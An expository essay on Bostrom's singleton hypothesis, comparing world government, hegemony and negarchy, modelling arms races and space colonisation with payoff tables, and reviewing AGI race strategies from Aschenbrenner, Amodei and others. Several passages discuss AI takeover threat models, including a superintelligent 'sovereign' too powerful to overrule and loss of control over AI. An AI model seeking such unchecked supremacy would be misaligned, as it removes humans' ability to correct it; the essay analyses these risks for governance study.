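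Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on Wendt's mechanism. Besides a decisive lead in AI and political support after a catastrophe, he mentions a lead in molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom, as a possible route to a singleton. He also expects better surveillance and communications, reliable lie detection and mind control to make a singleton more likely.

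He also names forces that work against a singleton. Cryptography could make it harder to form one that relies on strong central control, particularly as more of life and the economy moves online. People might conclude that a singleton's drawbacks outweigh its benefits and organise against it. Trying to impose one by force would be dangerous wherever opponents had significant power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that Wendt himself thinks powerful states may resist most, because they benefit from the present inequality.

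The singleton hypothesis sets no date, so no number of centuries without a singleton could refute it. But settling space would make a singleton harder to form. It would have to include any independent colonies that already existed, and orders to colonies light years away would take years to arrive. A singleton held together by shared values would depend less on such orders.

### World government, empire, hegemony and negarchy

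Political theorists and international relations scholars have their own terms for concentrated power. Some describe who has authority, while others describe only who is strongest.

| Term | Meaning | Supremacy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | One political authority over all humankind | Yes, if it can put down revolts | Yes |
| Wendt's world state | A worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence | Yes | Over security, and perhaps little else |
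| Universal empire | One ruler or people over all others | Yes, while it holds together | Yes |
| Hegemony | Leadership by a state that sets many of the rules for others, which remain sovereign | No | In part |
| Unipolarity | A distribution of strength in which one state far exceeds every other | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Negarchy | An order in which the members restrain one another and none rules | Only if they act together | In part |

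World government is the closest of these terms to a singleton, and Bostrom calls it one type of singleton among many. Richard Falk's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would have both of a singleton's powers. It requires compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership.

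A world government could be too weak to be a singleton. The philosopher John Rawls defined a world government by its legal powers, and expected it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire that was always fighting rebellious regions. Kant similarly feared that laws would lose their force as a government extended its range, and that despotism would then collapse into anarchy. A fragile world government would hold supreme legal authority but could not defend it.

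Wendt's definition of a world state is stricter than Bostrom's definition of a singleton in one respect. Following Max Weber, Wendt requires that people accept the state's monopoly on organised violence as legitimate, which excludes armed gangs and despotic empires that rule by force alone. Bostrom does not require legitimacy, so a world dictator whom everyone hated could still lead a singleton.

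Wendt would have member states give up sovereignty only over security. They would no longer routinely see each other as physical threats and would treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and binding decisions about force would follow a procedure that world society accepted. States could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even armies, and no single person would need the final say. Taxation could remain local, but a body that controlled all organised violence would probably have to settle territorial disputes.

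Universal empire is the oldest of these ideas. The poet Dante wanted one monarch over all other rulers because he thought a quarrel between two equals needs a judge with authority over both. He would have let kings keep their kingdoms, which fits Bostrom's point that a singleton can allow considerable independence within it. No historical empire came close to universal rule. Rome ruled much of the Mediterranean world, but Parthia and then Persia stayed independent even though Roman armies could easily reach them.

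Hegemony and unipolarity are even further from being singletons. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was much stronger than any other state and led many of the institutions that set the rules of trade and security, but it did not prevent China from becoming a rival. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, Shaw (2015) recalls arguing in 2000 that a US-led "Western state conglomerate", together with the international institutions it largely dominated, was an emerging global state, though a highly contradictory one. Wendt cites Shaw's book when he warns that anyone who drops the monopoly of force from the definition of a world state could conclude that one already exists. Under Bostrom's definition, the Western conglomerate is not a singleton as long as other powers can defy it.

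Negarchy, Deudney's word for an order between anarchy and hierarchy, is harder to classify. His paper *The Philadelphian system* (1995) uses the American union from 1787 to 1861 as an example. The union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, yet its member states had too little autonomy to form a system of independent states. The federal government collected tariffs and decided how western territories became states, so it had the kinds of control that Bostrom mentions. But it lacked secure supremacy, as the southern states showed when they seceded. The early union was almost the reverse of Wendt's world state, which would have a monopoly on force but might leave taxation to its members.

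Deudney now regards the hierarchical world state as impractical and prefers a worldwide negarchy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet he thinks security requires a "mutually restraining world government", according to Princeton University Press's page for his book *Bounding Power*. The term "world government" therefore does not show whether the order would have a single agency at the top. It would have none if the major members could veto decisions or leave, but it would be a singleton with many internal checks if it could reach decisions that no member was able to defy.

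### Near misses since 1945

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, Walker writes that human considerations kept the United States from using its advantage to create a singleton.

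American power was more limited than this suggests. The nuclear monopoly did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear technology under international authority, and it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb. *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* describes how the first Soviet nuclear test surprised American intelligence. A state that doesn't know how close a rival is to building a bomb will struggle to stop that rival in time.

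The United States may also have lacked the will. A participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable in a war that nobody could see as self-defence. Even if the United States could have won such a war, its restraint would have kept it from becoming a singleton. A singleton need never use its power to tax, but it must stop a rival's weapons programme before the rival becomes strong enough to end its supremacy.

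The UN Security Council's formal powers are more like those of a single top agency. It can make decisions that bind every UN member and can authorise sanctions or war. But it has no army, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, as Russia did in February 2022 to block one condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Wendt regards unaccountable violence by great powers as the main problem for any order short of a world state.

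Even when the five permanent members agree, the Council cannot always enforce its demands. In 2006 it unanimously demanded that North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons, and North Korea went on testing them. The Council also levies no taxes and does not govern the world's territory, so even when its members cooperate it lacks both of the powers Bostrom requires of a singleton.

The nuclear non-proliferation regime has lasted for more than half a century without a supreme agency. Nearly every state belongs to its central treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to the other members. Inspectors check how those other members use nuclear material. But a member may withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. India, Pakistan and, by most accounts, Israel built nuclear weapons without joining. The regime has restrained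 many governments, but it places no authority above the most heavily armed ones.

### A treaty that governs only AI

If every state joined an AI treaty and it were perfectly enforced, nobody could train or run a forbidden system, but states would still make their own laws on everything else. Article I of one draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would oblige the parties not to develop superintelligence and to prevent others from doing so within their borders. They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against its development in states that had not joined.

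An authority that deals with only one matter could be a singleton, provided it is able to do more. Bostrom's barely visible machine, for example, might only guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks. The AI authority would not qualify if it could stop a forbidden computation but not a nuclear attack on its own headquarters, because it could not prevent threats to its existence.

The answer therefore depends on how the treaty achieves perfect enforcement. An authority that could forcibly stop a nuclear-armed state from building a forbidden system, however the state responded, would need to be stronger than that state's armed forces. If it could do the same to any combination of members, it would have enough power to tax them or redraw their borders, even if its charter allowed neither. It would then be a singleton with a narrow legal mandate.

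The members could instead enforce the ban themselves. If a few great powers agreed to punish any violation, they would jointly dominate AI, but each would still be able to break with the others. They would form a singleton only if they could reliably make decisions as a group and hold every member to them. The ban might also be self-enforcing, because every government preferred to obey as long as the rest did. This would resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, but a ban on one technology governs too little of what people do to coordinate world society as a whole.

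*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent system with a constitutional mandate over a specific domain, and distinguishes this from world government. Lower levels of government would keep nearly all their functions and would periodically vote on whether to renew the mandate. The system would not be supreme as long as they could really end its mandate. If they lost that ability in practice, the votes would be a formality, and the system might have become a singleton without any change to its written mandate.

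Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn also seem to treat narrower controls as separate from a singleton. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's notes on their paper, they want the world to be able to establish a singleton, intensive global surveillance or thorough suppression of dangerous information if coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically. A surveillance regime could prevent one kind of disaster and still leave several independent powers at the top.

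### Is the concept too broad?

A tyrant, a world parliament, and a moral code that everybody follows can all be singletons. Alex_Altair and colleagues also include the possibility of a machine that has wiped out the civilisation it took over. Critics can reasonably complain that the term is so broad that we learn very little about any of these by calling it a singleton.

Bostrom's defence is that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but independent parties may fail to do so. Examples include arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. He thinks an intelligent species with this ability might develop very differently in the long run from one without it. For predicting whether such a race will happen, the existence of an agency that could stop it may matter more than its form.

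But a singleton that can solve a problem may not want to. In his 1998 mailing-list post, Bostrom said that the hypothesis did not specify what goals a singleton would use its efficiency to pursue. One goal he suggested was to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. A tyrant could be just as efficient at something terrible. The hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should welcome a singleton.

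The definition requires supremacy, but the defence concerns coordination. Independent states have sometimes coordinated very well with no world authority to compel them, as when they phased out nearly all the main ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Bostrom can reply that harder problems may need a singleton, but that would make coordination a matter of degree. The EA Forum's entry on the term requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. By that standard, a worldwide negarchy might qualify even if nobody in it was supreme.

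The complaint that Bostrom's definition is too broad is weakest when applied to the republic, the dictatorship, the machine and the upload. All four could have both of the powers he describes, and they differ in ways he never meant his definition to capture. Shared values are a more doubtful case, because people with the same kind of ambition can be enemies, as when two people each care only about becoming king. Even people who want the same result for the world may disagree about how to achieve it.

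A moral code has a similar weakness, because a fixed set of rules may not cover a new threat. Its followers could add a procedure for deciding what to do and making everyone comply. That procedure would then be the decision-making agency, and the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a government.

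## The case for a single world authority

The main argument for a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems. In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists four that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough, and evolution in directions that nobody would choose. He favours only a singleton "of a good type". His case depends on whether independent powers are unable to solve these problems, and on whether an authority that could solve them is worth the danger of creating it.

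### Arms races

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

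Now add an authority that takes 2 points from any state that arms.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each state now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If both believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out, but it must be able to detect violations. If it caught only 40% of them, the expected penalty would be 0.8 points, less than the 1 point a state gains by arming, so both would arm again.

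States can sometimes get the same result without an authority because they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each of two states threatens to arm permanently if the other arms once. A state that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by holding back if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only while the victim can still retaliate. If the weapon gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, there are no later rounds, so past success with arms control is weak evidence about what would happen.

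Rivals under a single authority may also have less to gain from arming alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom observes that a weapon that rewards striking first would be much less alarming if the states holding it had relations like those between Finland and Sweden. But he thinks the Cold War shows how badly states can fail to cooperate. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and scrapping most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet their arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Still, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and only nine possess them, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties.

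### A race to colonise space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the space race that worries Bostrom. Colonists send ships, which Hanson calls seeds, to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because he thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

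If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, the colony has *N*/*A* successors on average. Suppose colonies at the front wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives. Each then has ten successors on average, more than the one it needs to replace itself. Some colonies could launch fewer seeds earlier, pull ahead of the rest and still multiply. Their descendants become the new front, and this continues until the front moves so fast that each colony there has only one successor on average. Colonists who stay to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted.

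Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, because resources that are slow to exploit are no use in a race. Bostrom's summary, that the race would "burn up our cosmic commons", therefore goes further than the model. The result also depends on there being many generations of colonists, who in Hanson's model travel in short hops. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range colonisation with few generations, in which competition might lead to different strategies. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives might lose little by settling quickly first and building afterwards.

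A world authority would find it as hard as anyone else to enforce its rules on distant colonists once their ships had left, so it would have to control the launches or influence what the settlers wanted before they went. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". This is a reason to want an authority in place before colonisation begins, as one founded later might be able to do very little.

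### Inequality after a breakthrough

Rivals have a reason to insure each other before anyone knows which of them will make a great breakthrough. Suppose two states each have an even chance of gaining 100 units of wealth or nothing. Both might prefer to agree to split the gains, which would guarantee each of them 50. But the winner would have no selfish reason to hand over half afterwards, and if its lead were decisive, the loser could not force it to share. Since both can foresee this, neither can rely on the agreement, and they race instead.

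An authority founded in advance could make the winner keep the bargain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. But its remedy, which does not require a world authority, is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no winner gets far enough ahead to ignore everyone else.

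### Evolution in a bad direction

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a world in which minds run on computers and can copy and modify themselves. Minds that spend time on art, friendship or play would have less time to copy themselves than minds that only work. Competition might also push minds to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until very intelligent systems ran a thriving economy that contained nobody whose welfare mattered. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because small differences in growth rate compound. If two populations start at the same size, and one grows by 2% per generation and the other by 1%, the first will be about 138 times as large after 500 generations.

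Bostrom proposed changing what evolution rewards, for example by taxing the minds that only work and subsidising the others. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its competitors and eventually have little influence. He therefore argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could succeed.

The argument shows that such an outcome is possible, and Bostrom claims no more than that in the 2005 note. He writes that we have no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions. His remedy would require a much stronger and more intrusive authority than arms control would. The authority would have to decide which kinds of mind may multiply, and enforce that decision for as long as competition threatened to undo it.

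### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper makes a more general argument, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

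Bostrom illustrates a black ball by asking what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the materials. In any large population, a few people would have used such a bomb out of hatred or curiosity, or for extortion. Humanity escaped this because a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew in advance that making one would be so difficult.

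The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

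Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
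| 2b | Many people each have a reason to do a little damage, which adds up | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead by mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

Bostrom considers other remedies too weak or too harmful. Stopping all technological development would, in his view, itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little against the first type. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since a few would often be enough. He concludes that general protection requires both extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate against their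 immediate interests.

Bostrom's picture of such policing is deliberately disturbing. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that the system might have to exist before anyone discovers the danger, since it would take years to build and a dangerous recipe could spread in hours.

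In other respects the argument requires less than a world state. The global institutions need to deal reliably only with the very worst dangers. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would work as well as a world parliament. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not say whether the world should create these powers, since the paper hardly discusses the arguments against them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

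Bostrom's 2014 book offers another argument for a single world authority, based on how capable a civilisation must be to have a great future. A set of abilities passes the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a patient singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe, provided it was careful about existential risks and faced no opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already enough to pass it. Humanity could gain at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

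If this is right, humanity can wait for superintelligence but lacks unity and good judgement. But the threshold is defined by what a wise singleton without opponents could achieve, so it gives no reason to expect that a real singleton would be wise.

### A superintelligent system as the authority

A human authority might be corrupt or slow, or might miss violations, so some writers have considered giving the task to a machine. In Bostrom's 2014 book, an "oracle" answers questions, a "genie" carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals. A sovereign becomes a singleton if nothing else can stop it. It could then enforce arms agreements without a large bureaucracy and would never need to compete for votes or money.

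If a superintelligence became the single world authority, the outcome would depend on its goals. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow a list of values written by its programmers. Yudkowsky hoped, among other things, to remove a reason for fighting over who programs the AI, since the programmers' own preferences would get no special weight. If that worked, the proposal would help with the arms race as well as with the AI's goals.

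Nobody knows whether people's idealised wishes would agree about much. Someone also has to choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them, which could bring back part of the fight Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A mistake might be permanent because the machine, by design, would be too powerful for anyone to overrule. Yudkowsky later advised against attempting coherent extrapolated volition with the first advanced AI.

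### An international project and the Baruch Plan

The human alternative is for governments to develop AGI together and forbid everyone else to do so. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

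Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite communications network. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) explains that members had votes in proportion to their investment and use, although one of Intelsat's two boards gave each country a single vote. The United States dominated at first but gradually lost influence to the other members. Intelsat did not have a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a rival called Intersputnik. An AGI project would therefore need a separate agreement to stop competitors, and reaching that agreement would be the main difficulty.

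The United States proposed a similar authority for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, an international body would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the mining of uranium. It would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind, but by then they had little influence on policy.

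The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It expected the Western majority to outvote it in the new authority, and it objected to inspections and to losing its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

Supporters of a world authority can say that the plan was sound and governments were foolish to let it fail, but its failure also exposes a gap in the payoff example, which simply added an enforcer to the game. Real states have to create the enforcer themselves, and each wants to control the votes and have the others disarm first. If they trusted each other enough to agree on one, they might need it less. The plan's best chance may have been before the Soviet Union was close to a bomb, but even then Stalin had little reason to accept terms that left the Americans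 armed while he opened his country to inspectors.

### Bostrom's own objections

The 2005 note lists several disadvantages of a singleton. The first is that a bad one would ruin everything at once, because "all the eggs are in one basket". Suppose ten equal countries each have an independent 10% chance of falling under a terrible government. On average, a tenth of humanity suffers. If a single world government has the same 10% chance, the average is still a tenth, but either everyone suffers or nobody does. Concentrating the risk this way is worse mainly because nobody would be left outside to help or to start again.

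The more serious objection is that nothing outside a singleton could correct it. When one state among many ruins its economy, Bostrom writes, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, new technology can reach it from abroad, and reformers can point to countries that do better. None of this would work against a bad singleton, which could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. Such variety would help people notice mistakes, but the government at the top would have to tolerate it, and a government that had turned bad would have a reason not to.

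Bostrom's 2019 paper suggests some protection against that danger. A surveillance system might need permission from several independent bodies before it could operate, and it might show officials only the information they needed. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He says that how likely the safeguards are to work in practice needs further study. The two dangers are also not equally severe, because the world could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of its people but might never escape a tyrannical singleton. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should therefore prefer to keep the world divided, unless the disasters in question are ones from which humanity could not recover.

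A country that tried to impose a singleton by force could also start a war. Bostrom answers that preventing a singleton could sometimes be costly and risky too. That is true, but conquest would still be dangerous, and only a singleton formed by consent avoids the objection. He also expects some singletons to waste resources on extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether that matters depends on how much they gain from coordination. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, would outweigh a great deal of bureaucratic waste.

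### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

In his 2025 paper, Bostrom recommends open global investment, a model much closer to present arrangements. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including their host country's rivals. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some say, so their governments might feel less need to race. Bostrom thinks this could start sooner than an international project, which would be slow to negotiate and hard to protect from spies.

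He also argues that it would be fairer than a project run by one country. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If only its citizens owned a national AGI project, in equal shares, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, would be about 0.96. He estimates perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Open investment is more equal by this measure, but both figures describe extreme inequality, and people too poor to buy shares would have to rely on governments or charities to hold some for them.

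The proposal is meant to solve the problem of the broken bargain without a world authority. A host government might be tempted to seize a company that had become very valuable. To deter it, Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that the computers would stop if enough of those countries withheld their approval. This could protect foreign investors only if the host government could not remove the device that checks for approval, or build replacement data centres, before the other countries reacted.

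Bostrom does not retract his earlier views. He calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he is putting it forward for comparison, without a very high level of conviction. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and it could operate alongside international treaties. He is also neutral on whether there should be many companies or one. In the single-company version, the government could license one firm and suppress its competitors. This is not far from the position that Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, attributed to Bostrom's 2014 book, that AI development might be limited to a small set of government-approved researchers.

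His advice on timing has changed more. In 2019 Bostrom warned that it would be risky to wait until a danger was visible before building strong global institutions, because negotiations can take decades. In 2025 he treats further international agreements as something to add where desirable and feasible. He leaves the question of how to govern a world with superintelligence until later, when he hopes the needs will be clearer and superintelligent advisers can help. This may be realistic if AGI is only a few years away and no world authority could be ready in time, but it relies on the kind of late response he had earlier given good reasons to distrust.

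## The race for a national lead, and deterrence as the answer to it

Bostrom wanted governments to build strong institutions before a dangerous technology arrived. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the *Situational Awareness* essays, doubts that they can do this for superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful, because a government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realise that if it fell months behind, it might never catch up. He therefore expects whoever leads to determine the world order, and he wants an American-led alliance of democracies to lead.

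### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, which Fearon and others dispute. One reason he wants democracies to have this power is what a dictator could do with it. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse their orders. Robot forces would obey, AI could search every citizen for signs of dissent, and the regime might never fall. Aschenbrenner supports democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right and wants people to be able to keep correcting their mistakes.

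His other main reason is safety. A country that is far enough ahead can "cash in" some of its lead by slowing down to make its systems safe. If the United States had a two-year lead and needed to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, it would still be eighteen months ahead afterwards. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

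Aschenbrenner also explains why arms control could work in the 1980s and still fail for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He compares limits on superintelligence to disarmament to very low levels, where a small secret programme could overwhelm everyone who had kept the agreement.

He did not take an American victory for granted. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might build larger data centres. It could also steal the algorithms, because American AI companies guarded them badly. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to secure the laboratories.

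### An "eternal 1991"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a gentler version of the strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, it would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that the coalition's adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to competing. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies have the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The political theorist Francis Fukuyama suggested as the Cold War ended that liberal democracy might be the final form of government.

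Aschenbrenner's main military example, the Gulf War, also comes from 1991. But American predominance that year did not prevent other countries from catching up later. To make such a lead permanent, the democracies would need the ability to stop a rival from rising, which the United States lacked in 1991.

That is the first of the two powers Bostrom attributes to a singleton, the power to prevent threats to its supremacy. Neither essay presents its goal as a singleton, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing typically avoid even the term "decisive strategic advantage". Yet Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clear that it will win, and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept non-proliferation and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee against interference in their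 affairs. Since Aschenbrenner considers voluntary limits unstable, the winner would have to be able to enforce the rules for as long as they lasted.

A country could guarantee non-interference and still have Bostrom's second power, control over major matters, because a singleton need not use its powers. A country strong enough to enforce the rules on nuclear-armed states could probably break its promise too. Amodei's coalition is a less clear case, because democracies can quarrel and might not act as a single agency.

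The timing of the deal is also a problem. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" by the losing side, and he expects a period in which states are strongly tempted to disable each other's computing clusters. During that period, China would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break with few consequences. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. Without a way to do that, a losing state could reasonably prefer to attack while it still had the chance.

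### The race in American policy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The United States started the original Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb, though Germany never came close to building one.

President Trump presented AI as a race in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to a Fox News report cited in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). He had written the same thing about "AI" about a week earlier, so the new term probably did not reflect a new theory. *Trump at UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he claimed to be leading China "by a lot", repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and refused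 to "stifle growth". He did say that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary. He also rejected international oversight as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Aschenbrenner valued a large lead partly because it would allow the United States to slow down at dangerous moments. Trump's position leaves out this part of the argument. If the country is now far ahead, it can be more cautious, but Trump treats the lead as something to extend.

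Amodei now wants to use some of the lead. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His emphasis had shifted by September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He still wrote that declining to build AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers delaying it at signs of trouble, whether they choose to or have to. A six-week delay would use up a small part of a two-year lead but most of a two-month one.

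Elliot Leavy thinks Trump was right that whoever wins AI wins, and he objects to slowing down in an opinion piece titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Whether he is right depends on how far ahead the United States is, but people disagree about what counts as being ahead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could have the best model and still be behind in manufacturing, energy or engineers, and Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

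### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and act rationally. But in that case, China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded, and both countries would be tempted to neglect safety. An American leader with a decisive advantage over the rest of the world might also have one over Congress, the courts and the voters.

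Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to cooperate if it expected the other to do so. The arms race in the earlier example was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state did better by arming no matter what the other did. A small change to the invented payoffs turns one kind of problem into the other.

Suppose that racing can end in a disaster, such as a nuclear war or loss of control over AI, that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. The chance of disaster is 30% if one state races alone and 50% if both do, because they cut more corners. Without a disaster, the payoffs are the same as before: 4 for a state that races alone, 0 for its rival, and 1 each if both race. The expected payoffs are as follows.

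| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.8 |
| **A races** | 2.8, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A does better by matching what it expects B to do, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that B will too.

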